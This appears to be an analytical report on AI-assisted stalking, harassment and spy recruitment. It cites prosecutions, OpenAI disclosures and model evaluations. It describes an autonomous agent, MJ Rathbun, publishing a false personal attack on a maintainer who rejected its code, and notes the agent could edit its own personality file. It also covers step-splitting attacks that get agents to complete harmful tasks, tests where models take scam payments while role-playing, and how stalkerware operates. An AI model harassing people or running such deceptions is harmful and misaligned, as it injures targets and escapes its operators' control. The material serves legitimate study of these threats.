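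One can still write the rule as pV > c, where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the operator, and c is the cost of the campaign. V has no market price, though, and someone bent on revenge may not count his own time in c. If V is very large, a lower c won't change whom he targets, but it will let him do more to that person, because software can keep up several personas while he is at work or asleep.

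Partial success also counts for more to a stalker than to a scammer. A scammer who talks to someone for three months and gets no money has made a loss, but a stalker may have got what he wanted if the messages frightened his victim, even if she never believed them. His main deterrent may be the risk of punishment, because a former partner is often an obvious suspect and every additional message leaves evidence.

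Intelligence services have limited budgets and many possible targets, so they have to choose. When campaigns cost less to run, it can become worth approaching a junior clerk or an ordinary member of a religious group whom they would once have ignored. A source in the right ministry may justify thousands of failed approaches, but any approach that is exposed can alert everyone else the service is trying to recruit. A service may therefore prefer a few careful campaigns even when it could run thousands of careless ones for almost nothing.

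## Stalking, partner abuse and coordinated harassment

Stalkers and abusive partners usually already know their target. A former husband may know his ex-wife's friends, her shifts at work and the answers to her security questions. He may still have her passwords, or be able to pick up her phone when he collects the children. He wants to control her, get her back or punish her, and he may keep trying for years without expecting to make money.

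Such a campaign can involve as much deception as a fraud. Ahmed's *U.S. man jailed after FBI traced 1,100 IP addresses in cyberstalking case* describes Jeremiah Daniel Starr of Bigfork, Montana, whose victim thought he was her best friend. For nearly three years he also secretly sent her threatening messages from more than 50 phone numbers. He once fired a gun as part of an "elaborate ruse", according to the Justice Department's *Bigfork man sentenced to over 3 years in prison for cyberstalking*. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Neither account mentions AI. Like a scammer who plays both the girlfriend and the broker, Starr controlled two channels that seemed independent, so anything the woman told her friend about the threats also reached the person sending them.

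In other campaigns, the operator deceives people around the target. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Jason Michael Leidel, a Navy lieutenant commander, repeatedly emailed false allegations about his ex-wife to try to get her fired from her teaching job and get her and their children evicted. She presumably knew the allegations were false, but he needed other people to believe them. A judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Navy Commander Sentenced for Federal Cyberstalking* (2026). His case doesn't appear to have involved AI either.

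### What stalkerware collects

Stalkerware lets an abuser follow much of what someone does on her phone. Depending on the product, it may copy her texts, chat messages and photographs, log what she types, list her calls and show where she is. Some can also switch on the microphone. Installing it usually takes a few minutes with the unlocked phone, which a partner can often get. An abuser may not need to install anything on an iPhone, because someone who knows the owner's Apple password can sometimes read her backups and see her location from another device.

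Most counts of stalkerware come from companies that sell security apps. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found it on the phones of 31,031 of its users in 2023, about 6% more than in 2022. The true number of victims is certainly higher, since the count covers only phones that run Kaspersky's software and share data with the company. But scaling the figure up to all phone owners would be unreliable, because people who install a security app may be more worried than others that someone is watching them, and an abuser who controls a phone may remove the app.

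The count also leaves out abusers who use a shared password or an ordinary tracking app. Legal Newsline's *Anchorage man receives prison sentence for prolonged cyberstalking* (2025) reports that Rolando Hernandez-Zamora of Anchorage stalked his then-partner between 2016 and 2020, using location-tracking apps among other methods. Mahoning Matters' *Man cyberstalked partner and caused lockdown at workplace, feds say. He’s prison-bound* reports that he also caused a lockdown at her workplace. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

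A security app finds stalkerware mainly by comparing the software on a phone with a list of known products, so it can miss a new one. The owner can also check the settings for unfamiliar apps with permission to read the screen, see notifications or administer the phone. Specialists sometimes connect the phone to a separate device that examines its internet traffic, which avoids installing anything the abuser might notice. Short battery life is a weak sign because many other things cause it. Often the first real sign is that the abuser knows something they shouldn't, such as where the victim had lunch.

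Removing the software can be dangerous. When the reports stop, the abuser may realise that she has found it, and he may turn up at her door or become violent. Removing it may also destroy evidence the police could have used. Specialists in domestic abuse therefore usually advise making a safety plan first, and asking for help from a phone or computer the abuser has never touched. If she searches for advice on the monitored phone, he may see the search.

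### How stolen messages could feed an impersonation

An abuser who can read the target's messages can base an impersonation on real history instead of inventing a past. A model could write as her sister, using the sister's nicknames and mentioning yesterday's argument. If the target tested the sender with a private question, she might well get the right answer. The abuser could also read what she told her friends afterwards and learn whether she was suspicious, which a scammer normally can't do. Checking in person, or calling from a device he has never had access to, would be more reliable than asking a private question.

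No public prosecution appears to show an abuser combining stalkerware with AI impersonation in this way. Perhaps the closest is that of James Florence of Plymouth, Massachusetts. He hacked into victims' accounts to watch them and get private material, and set up alerts for changes to their online biographies, according to the Justice Department's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). He also programmed chatbots to pose as one victim. But prosecutors didn't say he gave the chatbots anything from the hacked accounts, and the chatbots talked to strangers, who had no memories of her to compare with what the chatbots said.

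### The chatbots that posed as a victim

Florence was an IT professional who had worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for ten years. Between 2008 and 2024 he stalked more than a dozen women, many of them relatives or close friends, through 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. He posed as the women, posted fake sexual images of them with their names and addresses, and urged other people to contact them. Some strangers then demanded real sexual images and threatened to send the fakes to the women's families, friends and professional contacts.

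For one victim, a professor, he set up at least three chatbots with her name, picture and personal details. The chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to find her. These conversations could be by text or voice, according to the Justice Department. One chatbot could give out her home address and invite the other person over, according to a court document quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*.

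These chatbots' task was easier than maintaining a romance persona. The strangers had never met the professor, so they were unlikely to notice mistakes, and the chatbots needed to retain little about anyone from one week to the next. At least one chatbot was on a website for AI sex bots, where users presumably knew they were talking to software. Those users could still turn up at her house, because the address was real.

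The chatbots let Florence impersonate her to strangers without being at his keyboard. But he had been stalking women for years before such tools existed, and he did most of what prosecutors describe by hand. In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. Many of the women were still getting messages from people who had seen what he posted.

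### Fake images sent to colleagues

Florence also used AI to make sexual images, and making images is the main use of AI in several other stalking cases. A&E reports that James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 and sent videos to one woman's boss and co-workers. The Justice Department says he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, and Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he created more than 700 illicit images. He also used phone calls, voicemails and texts, but nothing in the prosecutors' description suggests that software made the calls or wrote the texts.

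A fake video can harm a woman even when her boss knows it is fake, because she still has to talk to him about it and wonder who else has seen it.

In September 2026 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years (WHIO, *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment*, 2026). According to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026), this was the first sentence under the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for harassment alone.

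The same caution applies to the case of Jack James Erselius, a 20-year-old from Iowa who made AI-generated sexual images of minors. He was sentenced in July 2026 to 15 years in prison for 11 counts of cyberstalking and for receiving child pornography, according to the Justice Department's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

### Chatbots that stalkers confided in

Some stalkers have talked to a chatbot about their targets. Between May and November 2025, Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from near Pittsburgh, harassed 11 women, several of whom worked at gyms. He went to their homes uninvited, followed them from work, posted their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws. He violated court orders that two of the women had against him. When businesses in one city banned him, he moved to another, according to the Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident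 Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026).

Dadig used ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", according to the indictment described in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*. Prosecutors alleged that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to meet women. But Ward explains in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that the claim about encouragement came from Dadig himself. He may have remembered the replies as more supportive than they were, or told ChatGPT about a podcast and its critics without mentioning the threats. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and in October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

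Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Florida man and former Goldman Sachs analyst, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. He described his ex-girlfriend's hobbies and the places she went, and his messages soon turned to rape and murder. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents gave two months of his chat records to the local sheriff's office in May, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting.

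By then Zhou was also calling and texting the woman from app-generated numbers, and she had saved many screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Under the plea deal he received eight years' probation, with no prison time and no formal conviction.

The records contained only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. They are strong evidence of what he was thinking, and the officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning. They can't show whether ChatGPT encouraged him, tried to calm him down or helped with any plan. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, goes further than this evidence allows by saying that Zhou used ChatGPT to orchestrate a kidnapping, sexual assault and murder.

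The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a California woman's lawsuit over OpenAI's handling of the ex-boyfriend who stalked her. She alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions for months. She also alleges that OpenAI's safety system blocked his account, that an employee restored it, and that the company received at least three warnings about him.

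According to the lawsuit, the man used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to people she knew. If that is true, he used the chatbot for the same kind of work that Leidel did himself. People can easily dismiss an angry email from an ex, but they may take a report in clinical language more seriously, especially if they don't know who wrote it.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

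In all these cases, a person chose the target and directed the harassment, but in February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun may have attacked someone without being told to. It had offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name.

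An AI agent called MJ Rathbun researched Shambaugh and published a post attacking him that included false claims. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use online accounts and work with little supervision. The agent later posted an apology and made no other attacks. Shambaugh investigated the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on his blog, The Shamblog.

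With a reader's help, Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where the library's developers work. He reported on The Shamblog that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. One person is unlikely to have kept that up by hand, but the activity log can't show whether someone sent the agent an instruction just before it published the attack.

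The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They said they had given the agent short messages and little supervision, and had told it to answer comments itself. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the criticism it was getting, they told it to "act more professional". They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

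The agent's personality came from a short file in plain English that called it a programming "god", with instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be an asshole. None of this was an obvious attempt to get round a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had been added.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He was the victim and is well informed, but his estimates depend partly on what the anonymous operator chose to reveal, and no outsider has seen the agent's full records.

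Shambaugh also coped better than most people would. He understood at once that an AI agent had written the post and that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had already got data brokers to remove his details, and he had time to publish a reply the same day. An employer who found such a post about a job applicant might not know that software had written it, or that the applicant had only rejected some code.

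The attack was short and public, and the agent didn't pretend to be anyone Shambaugh knew. It is good evidence that an agent can research a person and publish a personal attack with very little human effort, but much weaker evidence that an agent would pursue someone for months.

### Whether agents keep up harassment

Researchers have begun to test how models behave when abuse or another harmful task takes many steps. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) is one of the few studies that measured harassment across whole conversations, using 2,000 conversations between pairs of models. One model played a prison guard and the other a prisoner who wanted more yard time or a way to escape. An OpenAI tool checked the messages for harassment. The overall level of harassment depended mainly on how much the guard harassed the prisoner, and some appeared even when the researchers gave neither character a personality.

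The result suggests that giving a model a role can make it hostile even when nobody explicitly asked for hostility, which might also explain MJ Rathbun's post. But the models are old, and the prisoner was another model that couldn't leave. A real target can block an account, change her number or go to the police, so an agent would have to find another way to reach her or give up.

Other tests measure whether an agent will carry out a harmful task at all. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of harmful tasks that require several steps, includes harassment among its categories. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) split illicit tasks into steps and had software posing as a harmless user request them, adapting each follow-up to the agent's last response. Agents completed substantially more of the tasks this way than when they received the whole task at once. This matters for stalking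 because many of the steps look innocent on their own. A request to find out where someone works, for example, seems ordinary until it is followed by a request for a letter accusing her of theft.

None of these tests followed an agent that harassed a real or simulated person for weeks. The two weeks of activity on the Chinese dating apps showed that agents can keep up friendly conversations for that long. A hostile campaign should need less consistency, since the sender of a threat doesn't have to remember personal details about the target, but a hosted model may refuse to write the threats.

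### What an agent could take over

The operator of a coordinated harassment campaign usually opens accounts, impersonates the target, and writes to her employer or family, and may also file false reports to get her suspended from a platform or a job. The table separates what AI has done in the cases above from what an agent might plausibly do.

| Task | What AI has done | What an agent might add |
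|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the target | Chatbots gave strangers a woman's details | Writing to people who know her and remembering their replies |
| Making sexual images | Image tools made them in several prosecutions | Probably little, since the tools are already easy to use |
| Contacting employers, friends and family | Wrote fake psychological reports, according to a lawsuit | Finding the recipients and answering their questions |
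| Attacking her in public | Researched and published one blog post | New posts whenever she changes jobs |
| Sending threats from many accounts | Not shown in these cases | Messages at all hours, in several voices |
| Filing false reports | Not shown in these cases | Repeated complaints under different names |

Some victims may already face kinds of harassment that these cases don't show. A reader calling herself Miss Kitty commented under one of Shambaugh's posts that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, forcing her to close whole accounts. Nobody has verified her story. A victim in that position may be unable to prove it, because to her 300 bots look much like 300 rude strangers. Experts quoted by Michigan Public warned that abuse involving AI is becoming harder to prosecute.

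The shortage of accounts that limits scammers would hardly limit a stalker. Starr's 50 or so phone numbers over nearly three years average about one every three weeks. The computing for three years of messages from one persona would cost less than $150, at the same rate and price that made Donnie's half of Jean Booth's conversation cost about $32.

But Starr and Florence were both willing to put in years of work, so labour-saving software might have changed their methods more than the amount of harm they did. It could make a bigger difference with someone who is furious for a week and would normally tire of it. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. If an angry ex set up several agents and then lost interest, the messages could continue until he turned them off.

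## Recruitment and intimidation by intelligence services

Intelligence services run long deceptions against individuals mainly to get them to hand over information or to silence them. Those they try to silence are usually critics of the government. Recruiting a spy has a lot in common with running a romance scam, while silencing a critic is closer to stalking, but with paid staff sharing the work.

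### From spotting to handling

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's own journal in 2013, describes how the agency finds and recruits spies. Intelligence officers call the person they recruit an agent, but this section uses "source" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

An officer first spots people who may be able to supply information that analysts or politicians want. He assesses each person's motives, suitability for the work and access to that information. He develops a relationship with a candidate, then recruits her by asking her to spy. Once she agrees, he handles her, which means training her, setting her tasks and questioning her about what she has learned. Eventually he passes her to another officer or ends contact.

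Spotting, assessing and developing a recruit closely resemble contact and trust-building in a scam compound, where workers sound out many people, drop most of them and befriend the rest. In Burkett's account, the officer begins as an associate, becomes a friend and then a confidant. Ideally, the target comes to believe that he is one of the few people who understand her, perhaps the only one. A small favour, such as help with a visa, leaves her feeling that she owes him something. His first request can be as trivial as Burkett's example of an internal telephone directory. Handing it over makes her more likely to agree to the next request, partly because people like to behave consistently. A small first deposit on a fake trading platform has much the same effect.

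Burkett takes his principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described how salespeople, fundraisers and "confidence artists" use them. Burkett wants CIA officers to use them better.

A scammer takes the money and disappears, but an intelligence officer may need a recruited source to keep working for years, and her information has to be true. CIA training therefore discourages blackmail. According to Burkett, people who spy under threat are often resentful, do as little as they can and may turn on the officer.

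In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, planning a single sale of information for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. This is Cherkashin's own account, and he had good reason to make himself look clever. But it shows the kind of improvising that scam syndicates also leave to senior staff.

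### The Silver Lining Playbook

In a case that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 and calls Silver Lining Playbook, people probably in China used ChatGPT to prepare the opening of such an approach. They drafted English emails from employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, which had a website and LinkedIn profiles for its staff and was supposedly a Hong Kong firm. But they wrote their instructions in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and mostly worked mainland office hours.

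Some of their questions to ChatGPT looked like spotting. They asked which states had the most federal agencies and officials, which online forums American economists and financial professionals used to find jobs, and what Voice of America hosts had covered in past interviews.

The emails invited state-level officials and policy analysts in business and finance to give paid advice. Each draft presented Nimbus Hub as an authority on geopolitics and cited the recipient's public-sector career as proof that they were exactly right for the role. The drafts offered good pay, with bonuses for performance and referrals, but described the work vaguely, often as relaxing and confidential. They always asked the recipient to move from email to a video call. A user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of one American in Shanghai so that ChatGPT could personalise the message.

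One user, who claimed to be a novice programmer, also asked how to install live face-swapping software, and ChatGPT answered from the program's public documentation. Since the emails led to video calls, the user may have wanted to appear as one of the consultants on the website. OpenAI published no evidence that anyone used face-swapping on a call.

OpenAI could not establish whether the emails were sent, found no evidence that anyone replied, and did not attribute the accounts to a government. It thought the false company and the interest in officials might have been part of an attempt at recruitment, but acknowledged that some of the requests looked like ordinary hiring messages. The case is evidence of how someone planned an approach, but it can't show that AI made the approach more successful.

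### When the target applies for the job

*Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), a warning from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes a familiar method in which fake consultancies and headhunters first request reports on innocuous topics and later demand sensitive ones. The warning signs it lists include heavy praise, pressure to move the conversation off the networking site, and a hiring process that takes weeks instead of months.

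In November 2025, Britain's security service, MI5, warned Parliament that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn "to conduct outreach at scale" and hoped to lay the groundwork for long-term relationships (PBS, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). The Chinese embassy called the allegations fabricated. According to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, the two profiles MI5 named probably belong to legitimate headhunters who work for Chinese intelligence. If so, a target who checked the recruiter's background might find a real person with a real career.

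Countries other than China are also involved. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) quotes Mike Burgess, head of the security service ASIO, saying that spies from "multiple countries" search professional networking sites for people with access to secrets. It also reports that 7,000 people referred to their work in defence and 400 said outright that they worked on AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

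On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes (those three countries plus Canada and New Zealand) issued their first joint bulletin on the subject. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that recruiters have shifted from writing to targets towards placing thousands of adverts and waiting for applications. China's foreign ministry denied this too.

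A job advert saves the service much of the work of finding potential recruits. Applicants identify themselves and send a CV, which contains much of a profile. They also expect a stranger to ask about their work and to pay them for it.

CSIS's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Canadian version of the bulletin, describes how the recruitment proceeds. Recruiters rank the CVs by likely access to sensitive information. They may interview candidates by video and ask about their contacts in government or, if they serve in the armed forces, their unit's activities. The candidate writes a trial report on a topic such as trade or defence in the Indo-Pacific. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged material for the next report, and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Candidates receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report, often from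 the account of someone they have never met.

The recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the recruit can plausibly deny knowing. In the recruitment Burkett describes, the officer eventually asks the recruit to spy, but here a person could go through every stage believing, or half believing, that she is a freelance analyst. She still risks prosecution, and the agencies report that some people have faced criminal charges or lost jobs and security clearances.

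Many applicants have no direct access to secrets, according to CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026). Recruiters are still interested in them, because an unclassified detail about a base or a policy can be valuable when an analyst combines it with others. Academics, journalists and freelance writers are therefore worth recruiting, as well as officials.

A week after the bulletin, the Justice Department seized 13 websites of supposed consultancies that had been seeking out Americans with security clearances since November 2023. According to the FBI's affidavit, the operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, paid through accounts in invented names and had recruits sign confidentiality agreements. The FBI blames Chinese intelligence, but the operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. The department didn't say how many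 people had written reports for the consultancies.

Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists received two such offers after publishing an investigation into China's pursuit of its critics abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" of Singapore who offered $300 an article plus unlimited bonuses. When he moved to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson" from a supposed New York firm sent a link to a document he wanted experts to improve. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information, so he may have been after the reporters' files.

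AI has already weakened some of the official advice on spotting these approaches. The Canadian guidance includes looking for spelling mistakes and running a reverse image search on the recruiter's photograph. A language model writes without spelling mistakes, and an AI-generated face has no earlier copies online. Other signs are more durable because they follow from what the recruiter wants and has to hide: payment from an unrelated person's account, a company with no physical address, and extra money for "non-public" information.

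### Zersetzung

Intimidation has a well-documented precedent in East Germany. The Stasi, its secret police, used the term *Zersetzung*, which roughly means decomposition, for covert measures to break up opposition groups and wear down individuals. In a 1976 directive, the Stasi instructed officers to discredit people by mixing true, checkable facts with false but believable claims that nobody could disprove, and to undermine their confidence by arranging failures in their work and social lives. Officers' methods included rumours, anonymous letters and phone calls, compromising photographs, and informants posing as friends.

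East Germany wanted a respectable image abroad, and jailing well-known critics damaged it. A critic whose career stalled, whose friends distrusted him and whose phone rang at night had much less evidence of persecution to show a foreign journalist than a jailed one. He might not know that anyone was causing these problems, and he could sound paranoid if he said someone was.

The Stasi continued to target the writer Jürgen Fuchs after East Germany expelled him to West Berlin. It arranged night-time phone calls to his home and sent taxis, tradesmen and deliveries he had never ordered.

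In a case of Zersetzung, a Stasi officer studied the target, wrote a plan and got it approved, then directed informants and read their reports to see whether the pressure was working. By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 or so inhabitants, and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants. Most of them spent their time on other things, so these numbers don't show how much labour one case took. Estimates of the number of people subjected to Zersetzung run only to several thousand, in a country of more than 16 million.

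A language model could write the letters and other software could make the calls, but it would be much harder to replace a friend of ten years who reported to the Stasi, or an employer who quietly blocked a promotion.

### "Cyber special operations"

A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a modern effort with many of the same features. The user had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The reports referred to more than 100 tactics, at least hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts, many of them fake. OpenAI searched the internet for traces of these activities and found some of them:

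| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone | Voice of America had reported on such posts in 2023, and an X account posing as his funeral committee had published an obituary |
| They provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguing, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of lookalike accounts | X had restricted his account, and lookalikes appeared in searches, but OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints |
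| They built a website exposing private details of more than 20 dissidents | The name matched a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024 |
| They posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law | No public trace |
| They forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to remove content, but did not finish the attempt | No public trace |
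| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams | No public trace |

The matches make it likely that the user knew about real operations. They don't confirm the staffing figures or the claims that some dissidents had given up, and someone writing progress reports for superiors has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But a private threat from someone posing as an immigration official would leave nothing for OpenAI to find, so the lack of a public trace is weak evidence that no one made such a threat.

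In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month, and ChatGPT refused outright. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. The operators went ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several sites, in posts that its own models did not appear to have written. The user said that teams in the province had tried the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

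The Takaichi campaign reached hardly anyone. Its most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. In another report, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments, which is a poor result for anyone trying to sway public opinion.

Audience size is a poor measure of harassment, though, because an intimidating message only has to reach its target. The user also described more than 50 fake accounts that attacked a pro-Taiwan account and sent its owner terrorist images in private messages. The pro-Taiwan account was still active in November 2025, as were those of Hui Bo and Li Ying, a prominent dissident who posts as Teacher Li, but that doesn't show how the messages affected the people who received them.

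Much of the pressure was offline. Officers might make false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord, according to the user. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. This tactic still requires people to put up the posters, even if software can spread the photographs.

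### What automation would change

*The Digital Case Officer* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what an intelligence service might do with AI agents. It was published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants American agencies to use them. The paper predicts that software could keep hundreds of trust-building conversations going at once, for months and in several languages. It draws on workshops and published material, not on trials. In its opening scenario, set in 2028 and written by a language model, software picks out a disaffected researcher and chats with him under a persona for a week before an officer takes over with the full record of the conversation.

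SCSP also maintains that no algorithm can build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. This is hard to reconcile with its confidence that software can build trust over months. Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment supports the claim that software can build ordinary rapport, but nobody has publicly tested whether it could persuade someone to commit a crime that might carry a life sentence.

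The job adverts suggest that such persuasion may often be unnecessary. They also weaken the argument that services will prefer a few careful approaches for fear of exposure. When the FBI took over the 13 websites, the operators lost some web addresses and some made-up names, and the Justice Department announced no arrests. A service that can replace its cover so easily can risk approaching junior staff, freelancers and people whose only access is a friend in the right ministry. Interviews, follow-up messages and the first reading of trial reports still take time, and language models are well suited to all three. They could also help a small service with few linguists recruit in languages its officers don't speak.

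State hackers already automate much of their routine work. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that used AI workflows to set up phishing websites, send the emails and monitor for successes. The human operator mainly adjusted the workflows. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Although this was theft rather than recruitment, an intelligence service that can read someone's messages may not need to recruit her, and if it still wants to, it can use what the messages reveal about her complaints and whom she trusts.

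Intimidation should be easier to automate than recruitment, since the target doesn't have to like anyone or supply accurate information. Posting insults, filing false complaints and creating lookalike profiles are also repetitive tasks. But operators would still be short of accounts. The user behind the Takaichi reports said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

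Each new source also adds work, because someone has to judge whether her reports are true, whether she invented them for the fee, and whether she is working for her own country's counterintelligence service. A model can compare a report with what is already known, but the most valuable reports contain information that nobody else has supplied. If software brought in ten times as many sources, a service would need more people to assess them or would have to accept being deceived more often.

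Intelligence services also need officers for meetings, equipment and escapes, although cameras and stored phone data are making meetings more dangerous and pushing more of the contact with sources online. SCSP wants an accountable person to approve each recruitment, each task for a source and any step that puts the source at serious risk. It worries that software might pretend to love a target, or exploit a bereavement, because that seemed the most efficient approach.

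It also warns that a source who discovered she had risked her life because of what a machine told her might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. An officer who took over from the software would therefore have a strong reason never to tell her.

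## Testing what models can do and what they refuse

Most of the real campaigns described so far are known because somebody caught them. They show that a model did a job for an operator, but not how often models refused or failed when other operators asked for the same thing. Controlled tests can provide some of that information, but their results are hard to interpret. A model might be capable of running a campaign but refuse, agree but do it badly, or do it well against a simulated target that believes everything.

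| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human trial | Whether people trust a model and do small things for it | Whether they would hand over their savings |
| Simulated target | Whether a model can get through the steps | Whether a person would go along |
| Refusal test | Whether a model helps when someone asks in a particular way | Whether it would help if asked differently |
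| Record of misuse | What a model did for a real operator | How many attempts failed or went unnoticed |

The Chinese dating apps, which CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) also covers, are a real case of misuse. They had 25,000 users, so we don't need a simulation to know that a model can keep up thousands of flirtations at once. But we can't tell from this case how many other studios tried the same thing and gave up.

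### Asking a model for advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much help models give a human fraudster. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Police and policy officials who work on fraud checked the scenarios.

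Each conversation consisted of twelve fixed questions, two for each stage of the crime, from planning and researching the target to avoiding detection and reaching more people. The user admitted to a criminal purpose in one version and asked for the same information under an innocent pretext in the other. The team put the questions to 14 models and collected 20,088 replies. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply from 1 to 6 on how usable the material was, and separately on how much information it contained.

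On usability, 88.5% of the replies scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or offered only generalities. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a fraudster could use the material straight away. Two open-weight models had lost their safeguards through further training, and 22.5% of their replies scored 4 or more. One of these two models wrote a backstory for a fake dating profile, though it also advised the user to be "authentic and honest".

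An innocent pretext raised the usability score by 0.86 points on average. It made less difference for romance scams than for identity theft, where models refused almost all openly criminal requests but refused less often when the request looked like security research. With romance, legitimate questions are harder to tell from harmful ones.

Mai and colleagues conclude that current models give fraudsters fairly little practical help unless someone works hard to get around the safeguards. That seems right for advice, but a scam compound already has a playbook and trainers, and is short of people to talk to victims. A model that won't explain how romance scams work may still spend a week chatting as a software engineer from Mumbai if it is asked only to do that. The tested models also dated from 2024 and 2025, and the questions were fixed, so the testers couldn't adapt to the answers as a persistent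 criminal would.

### Giving a model the scammer's part

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security firm F-Secure had ten current models play a seller on an online marketplace who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn.

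The table gives the results for seven of the models, out of 120 conversations each. The buyer walked away in most of the conversations the table leaves out.

| Model playing the seller | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Took payment in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
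| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |
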